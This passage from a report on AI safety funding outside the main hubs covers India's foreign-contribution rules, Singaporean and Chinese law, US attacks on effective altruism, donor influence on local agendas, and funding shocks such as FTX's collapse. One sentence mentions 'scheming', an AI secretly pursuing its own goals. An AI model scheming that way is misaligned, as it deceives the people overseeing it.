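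| At least 1 million rupees of foreign money spent in two years before renewal | Rules of June 2026 | A very small program could lose its certificate |
| Loss of foreign-funded assets when a certificate expires | Bill before Parliament | It could lose computers and unspent grants |

For a research group, India's 20% cap on administrative spending is a much smaller problem than its ban on passing foreign grants to other organizations. Salaries for research and training have generally not counted toward the cap, which is also twice the 10% that the Foresight Institute allowed in its last call. In other countries, a new group can often use a fiscal sponsor. In India, a registered charity could hire the researchers and run the project itself, but it couldn't send the foreign grant to their separate organization.

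Small programs could struggle to meet the spending test's minimum of one million rupees, about $11,000 at 90 rupees to the dollar. A discussion course that cost as much as the one in Nepal, $5,527, and ran once a year would spend almost exactly that amount over two years. If volunteers made it cheaper, the organizers might fail the test.

### The 2026 bill

The Indian government introduced an amendment bill on March 25, 2026. Under the existing law, an organization whose certificate is cancelled or surrendered loses control of its foreign contributions and anything it bought with them. The bill would extend this to organizations that don't renew their certificates, or whose renewal the government refuses. A new authority would hold the assets and could eventually transfer or sell them.

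Sriram (2026), in *The Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Bill, 2026*, gives the example of a hospital built with foreign money that now runs entirely on Indian donations. If its certificate had expired, the authority could take the building. An AI lab could face the same problem if it bought a server with an American grant and found Indian donors a few years later. It might then have to keep raising and spending foreign money just to keep the server.

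The bill would apply even to assets that foreign donors only partly funded. The owner could ask for the domestic share back, but only if that share was a distinct or identifiable part, which is hard to show for a single item such as a server. An organization can appeal when the government cancels its certificate, but Sriram notes that neither the current law nor the bill provides a hearing or an appeal when the government refuses to renew one.

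The bill would relax some parts of the law, cutting the maximum prison sentence from five years to one and requiring the central government's approval before anyone opens an investigation. But it would presume that directors, trustees and other senior people are responsible for an organization's offense unless they can show they didn't know about it or took proper care. This might discourage foreign researchers and donors from joining the board.

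The minister who introduced the bill said it was aimed at the misuse of foreign money for forced religious conversion or personal gain, according to The Pioneer's *FCRA Bill sparks row in Lok Sabha*. These concerns have little to do with AI safety groups, but the bill doesn't exempt them. ICNL (2026), a center that studies nonprofit law, reports that the government later sent the bill to a committee of both houses of Parliament. The June 2026 spending rule doesn't depend on the bill passing.

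Losing a certificate appears to be a serious risk. By Sriram's count in mid-2026, India had 14,449 active certificates, 22,498 cancelled ones and 15,212 that had expired, so only 28% were still active. Amnesty International's *India* (2026) says organizations that lost their certificates have often closed or cut back severely. But some of the groups whose certificates were cancelled may have been inactive or missed their paperwork, so the number of cancellations isn't a count of groups punished for their views.

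### An Indian group seeking an American grant

Suppose three researchers in Bengaluru have just registered a nonprofit and want $60,000 from an American donor to study how AI models behave under testing. They will probably need the ministry's prior permission. The donor has to commit to the grant before the researchers know whether they can accept it, and the application has to name the donor and the purpose. The law requires the ministry to decide within 90 days in ordinary cases, but applicants often wait longer. If the researchers get permission, they can spend up to $12,000 of the grant on administration.

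This system fits badly with the way AI safety funders work. Prior permission ties money to a specific purpose, even though general support is meant to let a group change its plans. Matching pledges would also be awkward, because each foreign donor contributing to the match might need separate permission. A small grant approved in five days is much less useful if the recipient then waits months for the ministry's permission. These difficulties may help explain why BlueDot doesn't send grants to India.

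The researchers could also accept money from an Indian donor without FCRA approval, provided the money really was domestic. Or they could sell services, because the law doesn't treat an ordinary commercial payment as a foreign contribution. An American lab could pay them to build a test for its models, for example. But the lab would decide what it wanted to buy, and the work would have to be genuine, because calling a donation a consulting fee would risk legal trouble.

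They could also work remotely for a foreign organization such as FAR.AI instead of running their own, since a salary for real work is not a donation. This might be the easiest route for three experienced researchers, but it wouldn't create an Indian institution that could train students or advise the government. The law therefore affects community building and policy work more than individual technical careers.

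### Singapore and China

Singapore's Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act, passed in 2021, imposes special duties on "politically significant persons", who include political parties, members of parliament and candidates. Officials can also designate other people and organizations whose activities have a political purpose. Those designated must report large foreign donations and foreign affiliations, and the authorities can impose further restrictions.

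An AI safety group that offers desks and research fellowships has little reason to expect designation, though it would have more if it campaigned on a bill before Singapore's parliament. The authorities have used the power sparingly. They designated a businessman in 2024, and the act also covers two human rights groups already under earlier rules on political donations. The Singapore AI Safety Hub has received grants from abroad without visible difficulty. The law may still influence which subjects groups choose, because officials have wide discretion and groups can't be sure what they will consider political.

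China's law on foreign nonprofits, in force since 2017, is much more restrictive. A foreign nonprofit that wants to work in mainland China must either open a registered office or carry out a temporary activity with an approved Chinese partner. Chinese organizations may not accept money from a foreign nonprofit that has done neither, so a funder in London can't simply send a grant to a new AI safety group in Beijing. To open an office, the nonprofit needs a Chinese government body that agrees to supervise it, and it must register with the police.

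By the early 2020s, several hundred foreign nonprofits had registered offices in China. Common estimates before the law put the number active there at around 7,000. The drop is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the earlier one included groups that worked in China only occasionally, and thousands of temporary activities have taken place since. Trade associations and groups working on health or education have generally found it easier to get a supervisor than those working on rights or law.

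AI safety is in a better position than human rights because the Chinese government has its own interest in the subject. Universities can also arrange research exchanges under separate rules. Concordia AI, a leading AI safety organization in Beijing, is a social enterprise, so it can earn money by advising clients. Foreign donors can still support work on China from outside the country, for example by paying for a meeting in Singapore that Chinese scientists attend. This may improve cooperation between governments, but it does little to build an independent organization inside China.

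### Political attacks in the United States

During 2026 several Trump administration officials publicly attacked effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Many people who fund or work on AI safety have links to it. In mid-September the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a senior official in the department, called the movement's ideology "dangerous".

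Forlini presents the campaign as an attempt to discredit fears about AI before they lead to regulation. It doesn't seem to have calmed the public, as 63% of Americans in a recent poll said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The statements she reports are rhetoric, with no announced limit on grants to other countries.

Two earlier steps went beyond statements, though neither was about AI safety. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to raise the tax on the investment income of the largest private foundations to as much as 10%, but the Senate dropped the increase, which would have left these foundations with less to give at home and abroad. In September 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to investigate organizations that finance political violence, including nonprofits and their donors. That order is in force, but it doesn't ban foreign grants.

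No American law appears to apply specifically to AI safety grants abroad. Funders still have to follow sanctions and ordinary charity law, so a grant from Coefficient Giving to a group in Geneva needs the same legal checks as it did a year ago.

The attacks could still affect what donors choose to fund. A foundation that fears an investigation may prefer a university laboratory in Prague to a policy group in Brussels that wants stricter rules for American companies. Outsiders would not easily see this, because grants that donors decide against leave no public record. Coefficient's commitments grew sharply in 2026, so there is no sign of a general retreat, but totals can't show whether its choices have become more cautious.

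If the US government restricted foreign grants, the effects would depend on where the money is held as well as on the donor's nationality. A rule for American charities could delay support for a Czech group from Jaan Tallinn, who is Estonian, because a Californian charity pays his grants. Such a rule would not normally cover grants from Macroscopic in Switzerland or GTR in Berlin. Changes in charity law would have less effect on an American donor who gives through an ordinary company and claims no tax deduction, but sanctions or a general ban on payments could still apply.

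## Whether funders shape what local groups work on

Critics of AI safety philanthropy worry that groups in Brussels, Nairobi or Manila may work on catastrophic AI risk because American donors care about it. Laws against foreign donations rest on a stronger form of the same suspicion, that the money changes what its recipients do.

One way to test whether funders shape a local group's work is to ask whether the group would do different work if the same amount of money came from a different source. The amount has to stay the same because any large grant changes what a group does, if only by letting it hire people.

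A funder can also change a country's agenda without changing what any group works on. For example, a country might have ten groups with budgets of $100,000 each, five working on catastrophic AI risk and five on discrimination by algorithms. If a foreign donor gives another $100,000 to each of three catastrophic-risk groups, that subject's share of total spending rises from 50% to 62%. A journalist who asked the groups whether donors had influenced their work would not discover this shift, because all ten could truthfully say no.

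### Five routes of influence

The simplest way for funders to shape local work is to choose whom to fund. Astralis wants more capacity for AI governance in Europe, and it accepts no unsolicited requests, so its staff decide which groups to approach. One of its grantees is the Simon Institute in Geneva, which had worked with multilateral bodies for years before Astralis existed. The money probably let the institute do more of its existing work. Choosing grantees this way can greatly affect a country's agenda without changing what any one group believes or studies.

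Funders also list topics in their calls. Through *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving invites founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns" and lists initiatives it wants to fund. According to Manifund, Coefficient automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. This filter would exclude a proposal from a founder in Nairobi to study how AI companies treat Kenyan data workers.

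The same funder's calls can favor different kinds of work, though. In 2026 Coefficient offered $10 million to $30 million for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in low- and middle-income countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). Coefficient excluded proposals to build AI tools for specific health problems. The Nairobi founder might have had a chance at this funding, but someone in another country would still have chosen the question.

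Applicants may adapt to a funder's preferences before the funder asks them to. Suppose a group thinks a $200,000 proposal has a 30% chance of being funded if it covers a topic the funder is known to like, and a 10% chance if it covers the topic the group would rather study. The expected funding is $60,000 for the first proposal and $20,000 for the second. A group that is short of money will probably write the first unless it values working on its own topic about three times as much.

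The closest documented example concerns mechanistic interpretability, a popular branch of interpretability research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in the field "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". Two interpretability researchers, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, joked in a 2024 paper that students need advisors, funders need grant recipients, and there is free pizza.

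This shows that people in the field suspect applicants of choosing topics to attract funding, but not that any particular group did so. WhiteBox Research in Manila chose interpretability for its first fellowship, which fits that suspicion, but the subject also suits beginners because they can study small models on cheap computers. Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its interpretability work, and a course that depends on a fashionable subject may struggle when large employers lose interest.

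In *Our Policy Plan 2026-2028*, the Centre for Future Generations says it plans a "Policy Incubator" to test new ideas that fall within its "mission and funding priorities". That phrase might be a small sign of funder influence. If it refers to donors' priorities, the center is openly screening ideas for their appeal to donors. But it could equally refer to the center's own priorities for spending.

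Training works more slowly. A donor pays for a fellowship, and some fellows later get jobs advising ministers or testing models for a government. The best-documented case is MATS, a research fellowship in Berkeley and London. Coefficient Giving's 2025 letter says that MATS admits 4% to 7% of applicants and that its alumni make up "a meaningful portion" of safety staff at some of the largest companies and government institutes. Coefficient presents this as a success, which it is for a funder, but critics of the field could cite the same sentence as evidence of influence.

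The last way funders could shape a group's work is by threatening not to renew its grant. There seems to be no public case of a funder threatening to drop a group outside the hubs unless it changed its work. The nearest case involves an individual researcher, John Wentworth. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) withdrew its recommended grant to him. Manifund reports that SFF cited public statements by Wentworth that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". He had already received a smaller, faster grant.

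That decision was about what Wentworth had said in public, not his research topic. The company that runs the fund's process has also said it doesn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. In 2026 it declined to process some applications that the fund's evaluators had supported. A policy group planning an angry campaign against an AI company now has a reason to soften it. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that threats are rare, because a group that gives in to a threat keeps its grant and has no reason to mention it.

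### The dispute over the EU's AI Office

The most direct accusation of influence in Europe is about the European Commission's AI Office. In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, published by the regulatory news service MLex, Bertuzzi (2026) reports that many officials in the office's safety unit have links to effective altruism. He says the movement's focus on catastrophic risks is gaining influence over a rival AI ethics tradition based on human rights. This could affect which risks the office makes AI companies address first.

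The office's purchases partly support this account. Five of the six lots in its €9.08 million tender covered particular risks, with a combined budget of €8 million. The lots for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control received 70% of that. The lot for "sociotechnical" risks, such as discrimination, received 15%, and the lot for harmful manipulation received the rest.

But officials with no connection to effective altruism might have divided the money in a similar way. The European Parliament and national governments wrote extra duties into the AI Act for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Tests for biological or cyber risks can also cost more than tests for bias, because they need rare experts and secure facilities. However, the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights as well as to public safety, so officials can choose which to emphasize,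 and their beliefs could affect that choice.

Even if those beliefs do matter, any influence donors have is less direct. "Links" can mean anything from a former job at a donor-funded organization to having attended a conference as a student. Donors don't pay the office's staff, so their most plausible influence is through training and earlier jobs. The office has had trouble hiring technical experts, and philanthropists had spent years paying people to become experts in these particular risks, though some of those people would have studied the subject anyway. To measure the donors' effect, a researcher would need to know how many officials came through funded programs and what they believed before they joined.

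### The ethics and human rights critique

Many AI ethics researchers object to AI safety's priorities. They argue that attention, money and political effort are limited, and that warnings about future catastrophes divert them from people AI systems already harm, such as a family that loses its benefits because of a faulty fraud detector.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends a simple definition, under which research belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This would include work on bias and privacy as well as loss of control. Most large funders in the field define it more narrowly. A group that shares the wider definition may therefore find that these funders will support only half of its program. After a few years of hiring for that half, it may look like a different organization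 even if its beliefs haven't changed.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, offer a broader account of how ideas and money reinforce each other. They describe the field as an "epistemic community", a group of people who share both values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four places where the community forms and spreads its ideas:

- web forums and career advice
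- forecasts about AI
- safety research
- prize competitions

In the paper's account, a student might read a book about superintelligence in a campus club, get career advice from the same community, take a job at an AI company, and spend evenings reading research on the community's forums. Members who move into companies, universities and policy organizations carry the community's assumptions with them. Funding speeds this up. The paper's example is the FTX Future Fund, whose 2022 grants strengthened the community and widened its influence on how other people think about AI.

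The study convincingly describes how the community maintains itself, but by design it does not examine rival communities in depth. Career advice, forums and shared assumptions are common in many professions, including AI ethics. Without a comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the pattern comes from the donors and how much is normal for any young field.

The social ties are unusually close, however. According to Transformer, researchers and grantmakers in the Bay Area often share offices, friends and partners, which can make groupthink look like agreement. The article also quotes a research team's warning that researchers who already fear "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, may read too much into ambiguous results, as some scientists did when they taught sign language to apes. A group in Prague or Singapore that gets its money, mentors and reading lists from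 this circle may take on its mistakes as well as its knowledge.

### The objection to imported priorities

African and Asian writers have long argued that foreign money displaces local priorities, though their best-known arguments were not about AI safety. In *The Importance of Research in a University* (2011), the Ugandan scholar Mahmood Mamdani criticized the consultancy culture at African universities. He argued that researchers there had learned to solve problems that clients defined, when defining the problem is the more important part of research. In *Public Power in the Age of Empire* (2004), the Indian writer Arundhati Roy argued that foreign-funded nonprofits end up answering to their funders, not to the people they work among.

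The Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane applied a similar argument to AI in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020). She wrote that the systems Western companies export to Africa are badly suited to its problems, hold back local products and leave the continent dependent on foreign software. She was criticizing the technology industry, and might well object to AI safety donors for other reasons.

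Mamdani's argument is the easiest to apply here. A Kenyan law graduate who takes a fellowship on catastrophic AI risk is working on a problem that people in Oxford and Berkeley mostly defined. Whether this displaces other work depends on whether money or people are scarce. A grant from Jaan Tallinn to ILINA takes no money from Kenyan work on data protection, because Tallinn would probably not have funded that. But it may draw a talented graduate away from such work, and Kenya has far fewer talented graduates interested in AI law than it could use.

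A good reply to the objection is that an AI system that escaped human control, or a pandemic that someone designed with AI, would also harm people in Nairobi. If the risk is real, Kenyans have as much reason to study it as Californians do, and they would have reason to be resentful if only Californians studied it. This reply doesn't settle who should decide how much of Kenya's small research workforce goes to this risk, and foreign donors currently have most of the money that can influence that decision.

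### Reasons to doubt that donors set the agenda

Many founders cared about AI risks before anyone paid them to. SaferAI's director worked without a salary from the organization, and Dušan Nešić ran the Belgrade office as a volunteer and covered its rent when the grant ran out. Donors' money can't explain why someone cares about a project they are losing money on. Unpaid founders might still adjust a project's details to suit a funder, so these examples are better evidence of why they chose AI safety than of why they chose particular topics within it.

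The ideas are also older than most of the money. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the fear that machines might dominate people to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Many leading researchers say Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings drew them into the field. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about a decade before Coefficient Giving's predecessor began making grants.

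When the FTX Future Fund collapsed in 2022, the Simon Institute lost its largest early donor. It replaced the money with a grant from Open Philanthropy and kept working with diplomats and international bodies. Its early work covered long-term risks in general, but it has since concentrated on AI. Donors' growing interest in AI may have prompted this change, but so may the interest that ChatGPT created among diplomats. The old and new donors also had similar beliefs, so the episode is weak evidence of what the institute would have done with money from, for example, a human rights foundation.

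Groups with a local donor sometimes choose the same subjects as groups with American donors. The KIRA Center in Berlin, for example, works on risks from advanced AI with money from GTR, a German funder. But GTR set out to reduce those risks, so the case shows only that a donor's nationality matters less than its goals.

Technology companies spend far more on lobbying than these groups can. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million to influence EU technology rules in 2025, according to *Innovation or irrelevance* by SOMO, a Dutch organization that investigates multinational companies. That is about 37 times what the Centre for Future Generations' Dutch foundation spent on lobbying and advocacy that year. Companies also began influencing AI rules earlier. In 2018 the European Commission set up an expert group on AI whose work shaped the AI Act, and 37 of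 its 56 members represented the technology industry. Another nine, from universities and civil society, had funding ties to large technology companies.

This is a strong argument against the idea that philanthropists control European AI policy, but a much weaker one against the idea that funders shape what local groups work on, because a small donor can dominate a small organization even when both are tiny next to Google.

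SOMO also asked company-funded think tanks whether sponsors influenced them. One, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, called the suggestion "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense" and said it would have reached the same conclusions without the companies' money. SOMO accepts that such groups may believe their own analysis, but thinks companies fund them because that analysis usually helps the companies. An AI safety donor who picks groups that already agree with them is also funding groups for their views, though the donor doesn't normally profit from the resulting policy.

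### What grantees and funders say about independence

Almost every policy organization describes itself as independent, whoever funds it. The Centre for Future Generations calls itself independent and "entirely philanthropically funded". The European Policy Centre, a general Brussels think tank with an income of €5.8 million in 2025, states on its *Financing* page for that year that "none of the financing it receives affects its independence in any way". In 2021 it held an event on EU competition rules in partnership with Apple, and two of the speakers came from groups that Apple funds, according to SOMO. The event shows why outsiders want more than a general assurance of independence, though it doesn't prove that Apple changed the think tank's views.

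Specific promises are more useful because someone can check them. FAR.AI has a 10% cap on income from AI developers and keeps the right to publish what it learns. It reports in *We are committed to transparency* that it has turned down contracts that would have restricted that right. It may hold back a finding to prevent harm, for example until a company has fixed a vulnerability, but not to protect a company from its competitors. CAIDP Europe's *Funding Policy* rules out money that would put the group's mission at risk or damage its relationship with its partners. This promise is harder to check because the group itself decides what counts as a risk.

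Coefficient Giving's main promise is to give away future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that this October policy is meant to keep Coefficient's AI policy work "credibly independent". Coefficient may choose other recipients later. It expects its investments in such companies to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, so without the policy its conflict of interest would have been large.

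The policy reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't quite remove it, because Coefficient has supported the Against Malaria Foundation for 15 years. Suppose a donated stake rises from $100 million to $300 million after a government adopts a rule that Coefficient's grantees recommended. The malaria charity gains $200 million. If Coefficient then gives the charity $50 million less than planned, it has that much more for other causes, which is a much smaller temptation than keeping the whole gain.

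The policy does not cover the donors' own fortunes. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth tied to AI. New donors will often be even more exposed, since many are founders or employees of AI companies. The Next Web argues that the money comes from "the same handful of companies", whether through founders' shares, employees' shares or company budgets. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, makes the same complaint about the movement as a whole.

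Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* quotes Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, as saying that creating guardrails for AI is "a really natural role for philanthropy" because governments move more slowly and "you don't necessarily want" companies regulating themselves. He may be right, but an AI company's employees could donate generously to safety research and still be reluctant to support groups that want their employer to stop building its next model.

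The equity policy addresses the lesser concern for most groups outside the hubs. A think tank in Nairobi has little reason to think that Coefficient picks grantees to raise a share price. Coefficient's sincere opinions about which problems matter are far more likely to affect the think tank's work, and the policy doesn't change those opinions.

### What theory and foreign aid suggest

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out resource dependence theory in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They argued that an organization responds to whoever controls the resources it needs, and that the pressure is stronger when the resource is more important, the provider is freer to grant or withhold it, and the organization has fewer alternatives.

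On this theory, many groups in this report should feel strong pressure. A single donor provides more than half of a group's known funding in every case where the share can be calculated, and donors can usually decline to renew a grant for any reason. Core funding reduces the pressure while the grant lasts, because the group can spend it on whatever it considers useful. The Centre for Future Generations should have been freer than most in its early years, since its founding donors promised to cover its basic costs for five years.

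Funders can also depend on local groups. Coefficient says it receives few promising proposals for policy work in neglected countries. If a country has only one capable AI policy group, a funder that wants work done there needs that group almost as much as the group needs the funder. The group's director can refuse a topic and probably still get the grant. The group loses this advantage if a second capable group opens or the funder decides the country isn't important after all.

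Political scientists have studied foreign funding for democracy groups and development organizations much more closely than funding for AI safety. In *The Taming of Democracy Assistance* (2015), Sarah Bush found that as organizations promoting democracy abroad competed for government grants over several decades, they kept promoting democracy but moved toward programs that had measurable results and didn't threaten the rulers of the countries they worked in.

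Khaldoun AbouAssi came closer to a direct test in *Hands in the Pockets of Mercurial Donors* (2013). He compared four Lebanese environmental groups that shared a donor whose priorities had changed. Their reactions ranged from giving up the donor's money to going along with its new priorities, so having the same donor was not enough to predict what a group would do.

If AI safety follows this pattern, foreign donors will seldom turn a human rights group into an AI safety group. More often, a group will keep its general purpose but drop a program that is hard to fund, favor results it can count, and describe its work in the donor's vocabulary. Groups with one donor and short project grants will probably change most. The effect is probably weaker in AI safety than in foreign aid, because government aid agencies often specify activities in detail, whereas many AI safety funders give core support.

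Climate groups in Brussels have a similar mixture of donors. CAN Europe's *Funding* page lists American philanthropies such as Bloomberg Philanthropies and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund alongside the Belgian government and several European Commission programs. Carbon Market Watch, which also receives foundation and public money, says it sets its priorities and positions "independently from our funders". Most AI safety groups lack public money as an alternative, so resource dependence theory would predict that the climate groups face less pressure from any one foundation.

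### Three agendas compared

If funders determined what groups work on, groups with different funders should have different agendas. The table compares three organizations that try to influence how governments deal with AI.

| Group | Main known funding | Stated agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Simon Institute, Geneva | Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Astralis | International governance of advanced AI; training for diplomats |
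| Centre for Future Generations, Brussels | Tanka and Dreamery foundations, plus donors to single programs | Advanced AI, biotechnology, neurotechnology and climate interventions |
| CAIDP Europe, Brussels | Foundations, individuals and civil society organizations | AI policy based on fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law |

As expected, the group with the most money from catastrophic-risk donors focuses most narrowly on advanced AI, while the Centre for Future Generations, which has broader European backing, covers four technologies. In its policy plan, the Centre wants Europe to lead an ethical exploration of whether and how to use technology that cools the planet. It also argues that the EU has no clear strategy for neurotechnology, which it calls the next frontier of surveillance capitalism. Few of the funders in this report would pay for either program as AI safety.

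This pattern would appear whether donors steered the groups or each group chose its agenda first and then looked for donors who liked it. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, could have started its climate program because money was available, or could have raised money for a program it already had. Knowing whether the program began before its first grant would help, but it wouldn't settle the question, because a founder can design a program with a likely donor in mind months before the first grant.

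The groups also differ in location and in their founders' careers, which can shape their agendas regardless of who funds them. A group in Geneva naturally works with the United Nations, and one in Brussels with the EU. A lawyer who has spent years on human rights is likely to approach AI through rights. Comparing the agendas of only three organizations can't separate the effect of funding from these other influences. Public agendas may also differ from daily work, especially when a group writes them partly for donors.

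A better test would follow similar applicants after some of them get money and others don't. The July 2026 round on grantmaking.ai offers a start, because most of the 91 projects its reviewers endorsed had to look elsewhere for money. A researcher could record what all 91 applicants planned to study and check again in two years. If the funded ones had moved closer to the donor's interests than the others, that would be good evidence of influence. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because the reviewers presumably funded the projects they liked best. A funder could remove that problem, and lose almost nothing, by choosing among equally good proposals by lottery.

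## How secure the money is

A group can risk disagreeing with its main donor only if it could survive without the donor's money. Groups lose that money when a donor changes priorities, becomes poorer, closes a fund or takes too long to decide.

### How grants end

A donor can change priorities even while its budget is growing. Coefficient Giving sharply increased its AI grantmaking this year but closed one request for proposals because its staff needed the time to headhunt founders, as *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains. The Future of Life Institute has paused its PhD fellowship while it reassesses the program. Jed McCaleb's foundation, the Navigation Fund, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund thinks the money never came, and the fund's website no longer mentions it.

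Some funds close or dwindle, as the Long-Term Future Fund did. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, set up a safety fund of more than $10 million in 2023. The Forum has announced no grantees in 2026 and appears to be winding the fund down.

One resignation can delay a funder's decisions, because few funders have a second person who knows every application. The head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety program left in July 2026, during the summer when the foundation missed its decision dates, and by November its website still named no successor. The departure may not have caused the delay.

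Even a published award isn't certain. The Survival and Flourishing Fund cut its 2026 total by about $1.4 million in the two weeks after announcing it and warns that some details may still change.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched its Future Fund in February 2022. According to Daily Nous' *Cryptocurrency Chaos Affects Academic Grants (updated)* (2022), the fund's team resigned on November 10 that year. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. The New York Times reported that FTX and its executives had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organizations, though $500 million of that was a single investment in Anthropic.

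After FTX collapsed, some researchers never received the money it had promised them, and others tried to repay their grants before a court could order them to, according to the Reuters report *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023). Multi-year grants stopped partway through. The American news organization ProPublica had received the first part of a $5 million grant from a foundation related to FTX, but the payments due in 2023 and 2024 were put on hold, according to Fortune (2022).

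US bankruptcy law let FTX try to recover payments made in the 90 days before it filed, a period that began in mid-August 2022. A second kind of claim is harder to prove but reaches back two years, so it could in principle have covered every grant the Future Fund made. In early February 2023, FTX told recipients of its payments to return them by the end of the month. The notice did not mention the Future Fund directly, and none of the fund's grantees had received a formal demand letter by April, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*. But FTX had until November 2024 to file claims, and until then a cautious director couldn't assume that grant money in the bank was safe to spend.

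One of the most visible cases outside the hubs was in the Czech Republic, where FTX's foundation sent 107 million crowns, about $4.5 million, to buy and run a chateau in the village of Hostačov, according to the news site iRozhlas. The recipient was the European Summer Program on Rationality, an education group rather than an AI safety organization. It had agreed to be the project's fiscal sponsor partly because it already had an equivalency determination, and a separate legal entity owned the building. When critics called for the group to return the money, it replied that it knew of no legal way to do so that would reliably get the money to FTX's customers. The grant had arrived about four months before FTX collapsed, probably just too early for the 90-day rule to apply.

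The Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley had a much easier choice about its $1.25 million FTX grant, because it had spent little of the money and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. ARC said in *Funding from FTX* that the grant morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and it set the money aside to return. It acknowledged that the question was harder for groups that had already spent the money and had poorer fundraising prospects. Many groups outside the hubs were in that position. Effective Ventures also eventually repaid its FTX money.

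The Simon Institute is the clearest known case of a group outside the hubs replacing a lost donor. It recovered with a grant from Open Philanthropy, so its recovery depended heavily on another large funder having money and sharing the old donor's interests.

Open Philanthropy also gave $753,162 to help individual Future Fund grantees change careers, in addition to its grants to affected organizations. A grantmaker who had started in October 2022 worked full-time on Future Fund cases until about late January, while Open Philanthropy had nobody in overall charge of technical AI safety grants. New applicants who had never dealt with FTX may have waited longer as a result.

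Open Philanthropy's assets had also fallen by 50%, according to a Longterm Wiki summary of the foundation's 2023 annual report, which describes the effects of FTX's collapse as well. It still gave more than $750 million, because a foundation with large assets can keep giving after a bad year. FTX's grantees were lucky that their main alternative funder could do this.

### A late renewal and a weaker dollar

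Most threats to a group's funding are less dramatic than the collapse of FTX. Suppose a policy group in Berlin spends €50,000 a month. An American donor gives it the equivalent of €35,000 a month in dollars, which is 70% of its income, and European donors give the other €15,000. Its savings, also held in dollars, are worth €600,000, enough for 12 months of costs.

The American grant ends, and its renewal starts six months late and doesn't cover the missed months. The dollar falls 10% against the euro as the delay begins.

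1. The group's savings fall to €540,000 because of the exchange rate.
2. It spends €35,000 of them a month for six months, which leaves €330,000.
3. The renewed grant is for the same number of dollars, but is now worth only €31,500 a month. The group therefore loses €3,500 a month from then on.

The group survives with 6.6 months of costs in the bank. The delay cost it €210,000, far more than the €60,000 it lost on its savings when the dollar fell. The weaker dollar also leaves a gap of €42,000 a year, about 70% of the cost of the Berlin researcher in the earlier salary example. Holding the savings in euros would have avoided the €60,000 loss. To avoid the yearly gap, the donor would have to set the grant in euros or increase it.

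### When staff need notice

During the delay, the director doesn't know whether the renewal will come. Without it, the savings would last about 15 months, but the group must keep enough to pay staff through their notice periods and cover any severance.

The table shows the latest time to give notice, in months from the end of the main grant. It assumes that the European donors keep paying, that everyone has worked there for three years, that gross pay is €30,000 a month, and that closing the office costs €20,000. For comparison, it applies the same costs and the weaker dollar everywhere. The notice periods are legal minimums, and many contracts promise more.

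| Place | Minimum notice | Legal severance | Latest notice with 12 months' savings | With 6 months' savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Usually none | None | Month 14 | Month 7 |
| Germany | One month, to the end of a calendar month | Usually none | Month 13 | Month 6 |
| Belgium | 13 weeks | None beyond notice | Month 11 | Month 4 |
| Czech Republic | Two months | Three months' pay | Month 10 | Month 2 |

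Rules that protect employees make it more important for a small group to have savings. With a year of savings, the group can wait for the late renewal in any of these places. With six months, a Belgian director would have to give staff notice two months before the money arrived and a Czech director four months before, so either might dismiss a whole team that the donor was about to fund again.

Waiting too long is also risky for the director, because the head of a German charitable company that can't pay its debts has at most three weeks to file for insolvency and can be personally liable for filing late. Fixed-term contracts that end with the grant avoid the final notice period, but a German employer normally can't end one early unless the contract allows it. Staff may also leave once they hear that the renewal is late, so a group can lose its best researchers even if it has enough money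 to cover the delay.

### Donors who could lose money together

Having several donors protects a group less if the donors' wealth rises and falls together. Suppose a group has four donors, each with a 10% chance of stopping within two years. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all four stop is one in 10,000. If a crash in AI shares would make all four stop, and nothing else would make any of them stop, the chance is one in ten. The measures of donor dependence described earlier would give the group the same score in both cases.

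Chen asked people in AI safety how likely leading AI companies were to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One replied that the chance was "not that low" and that Claude put it at 10%. These are guesses, but an organization hiring people on permanent contracts has good reason to worry about a 10% risk.

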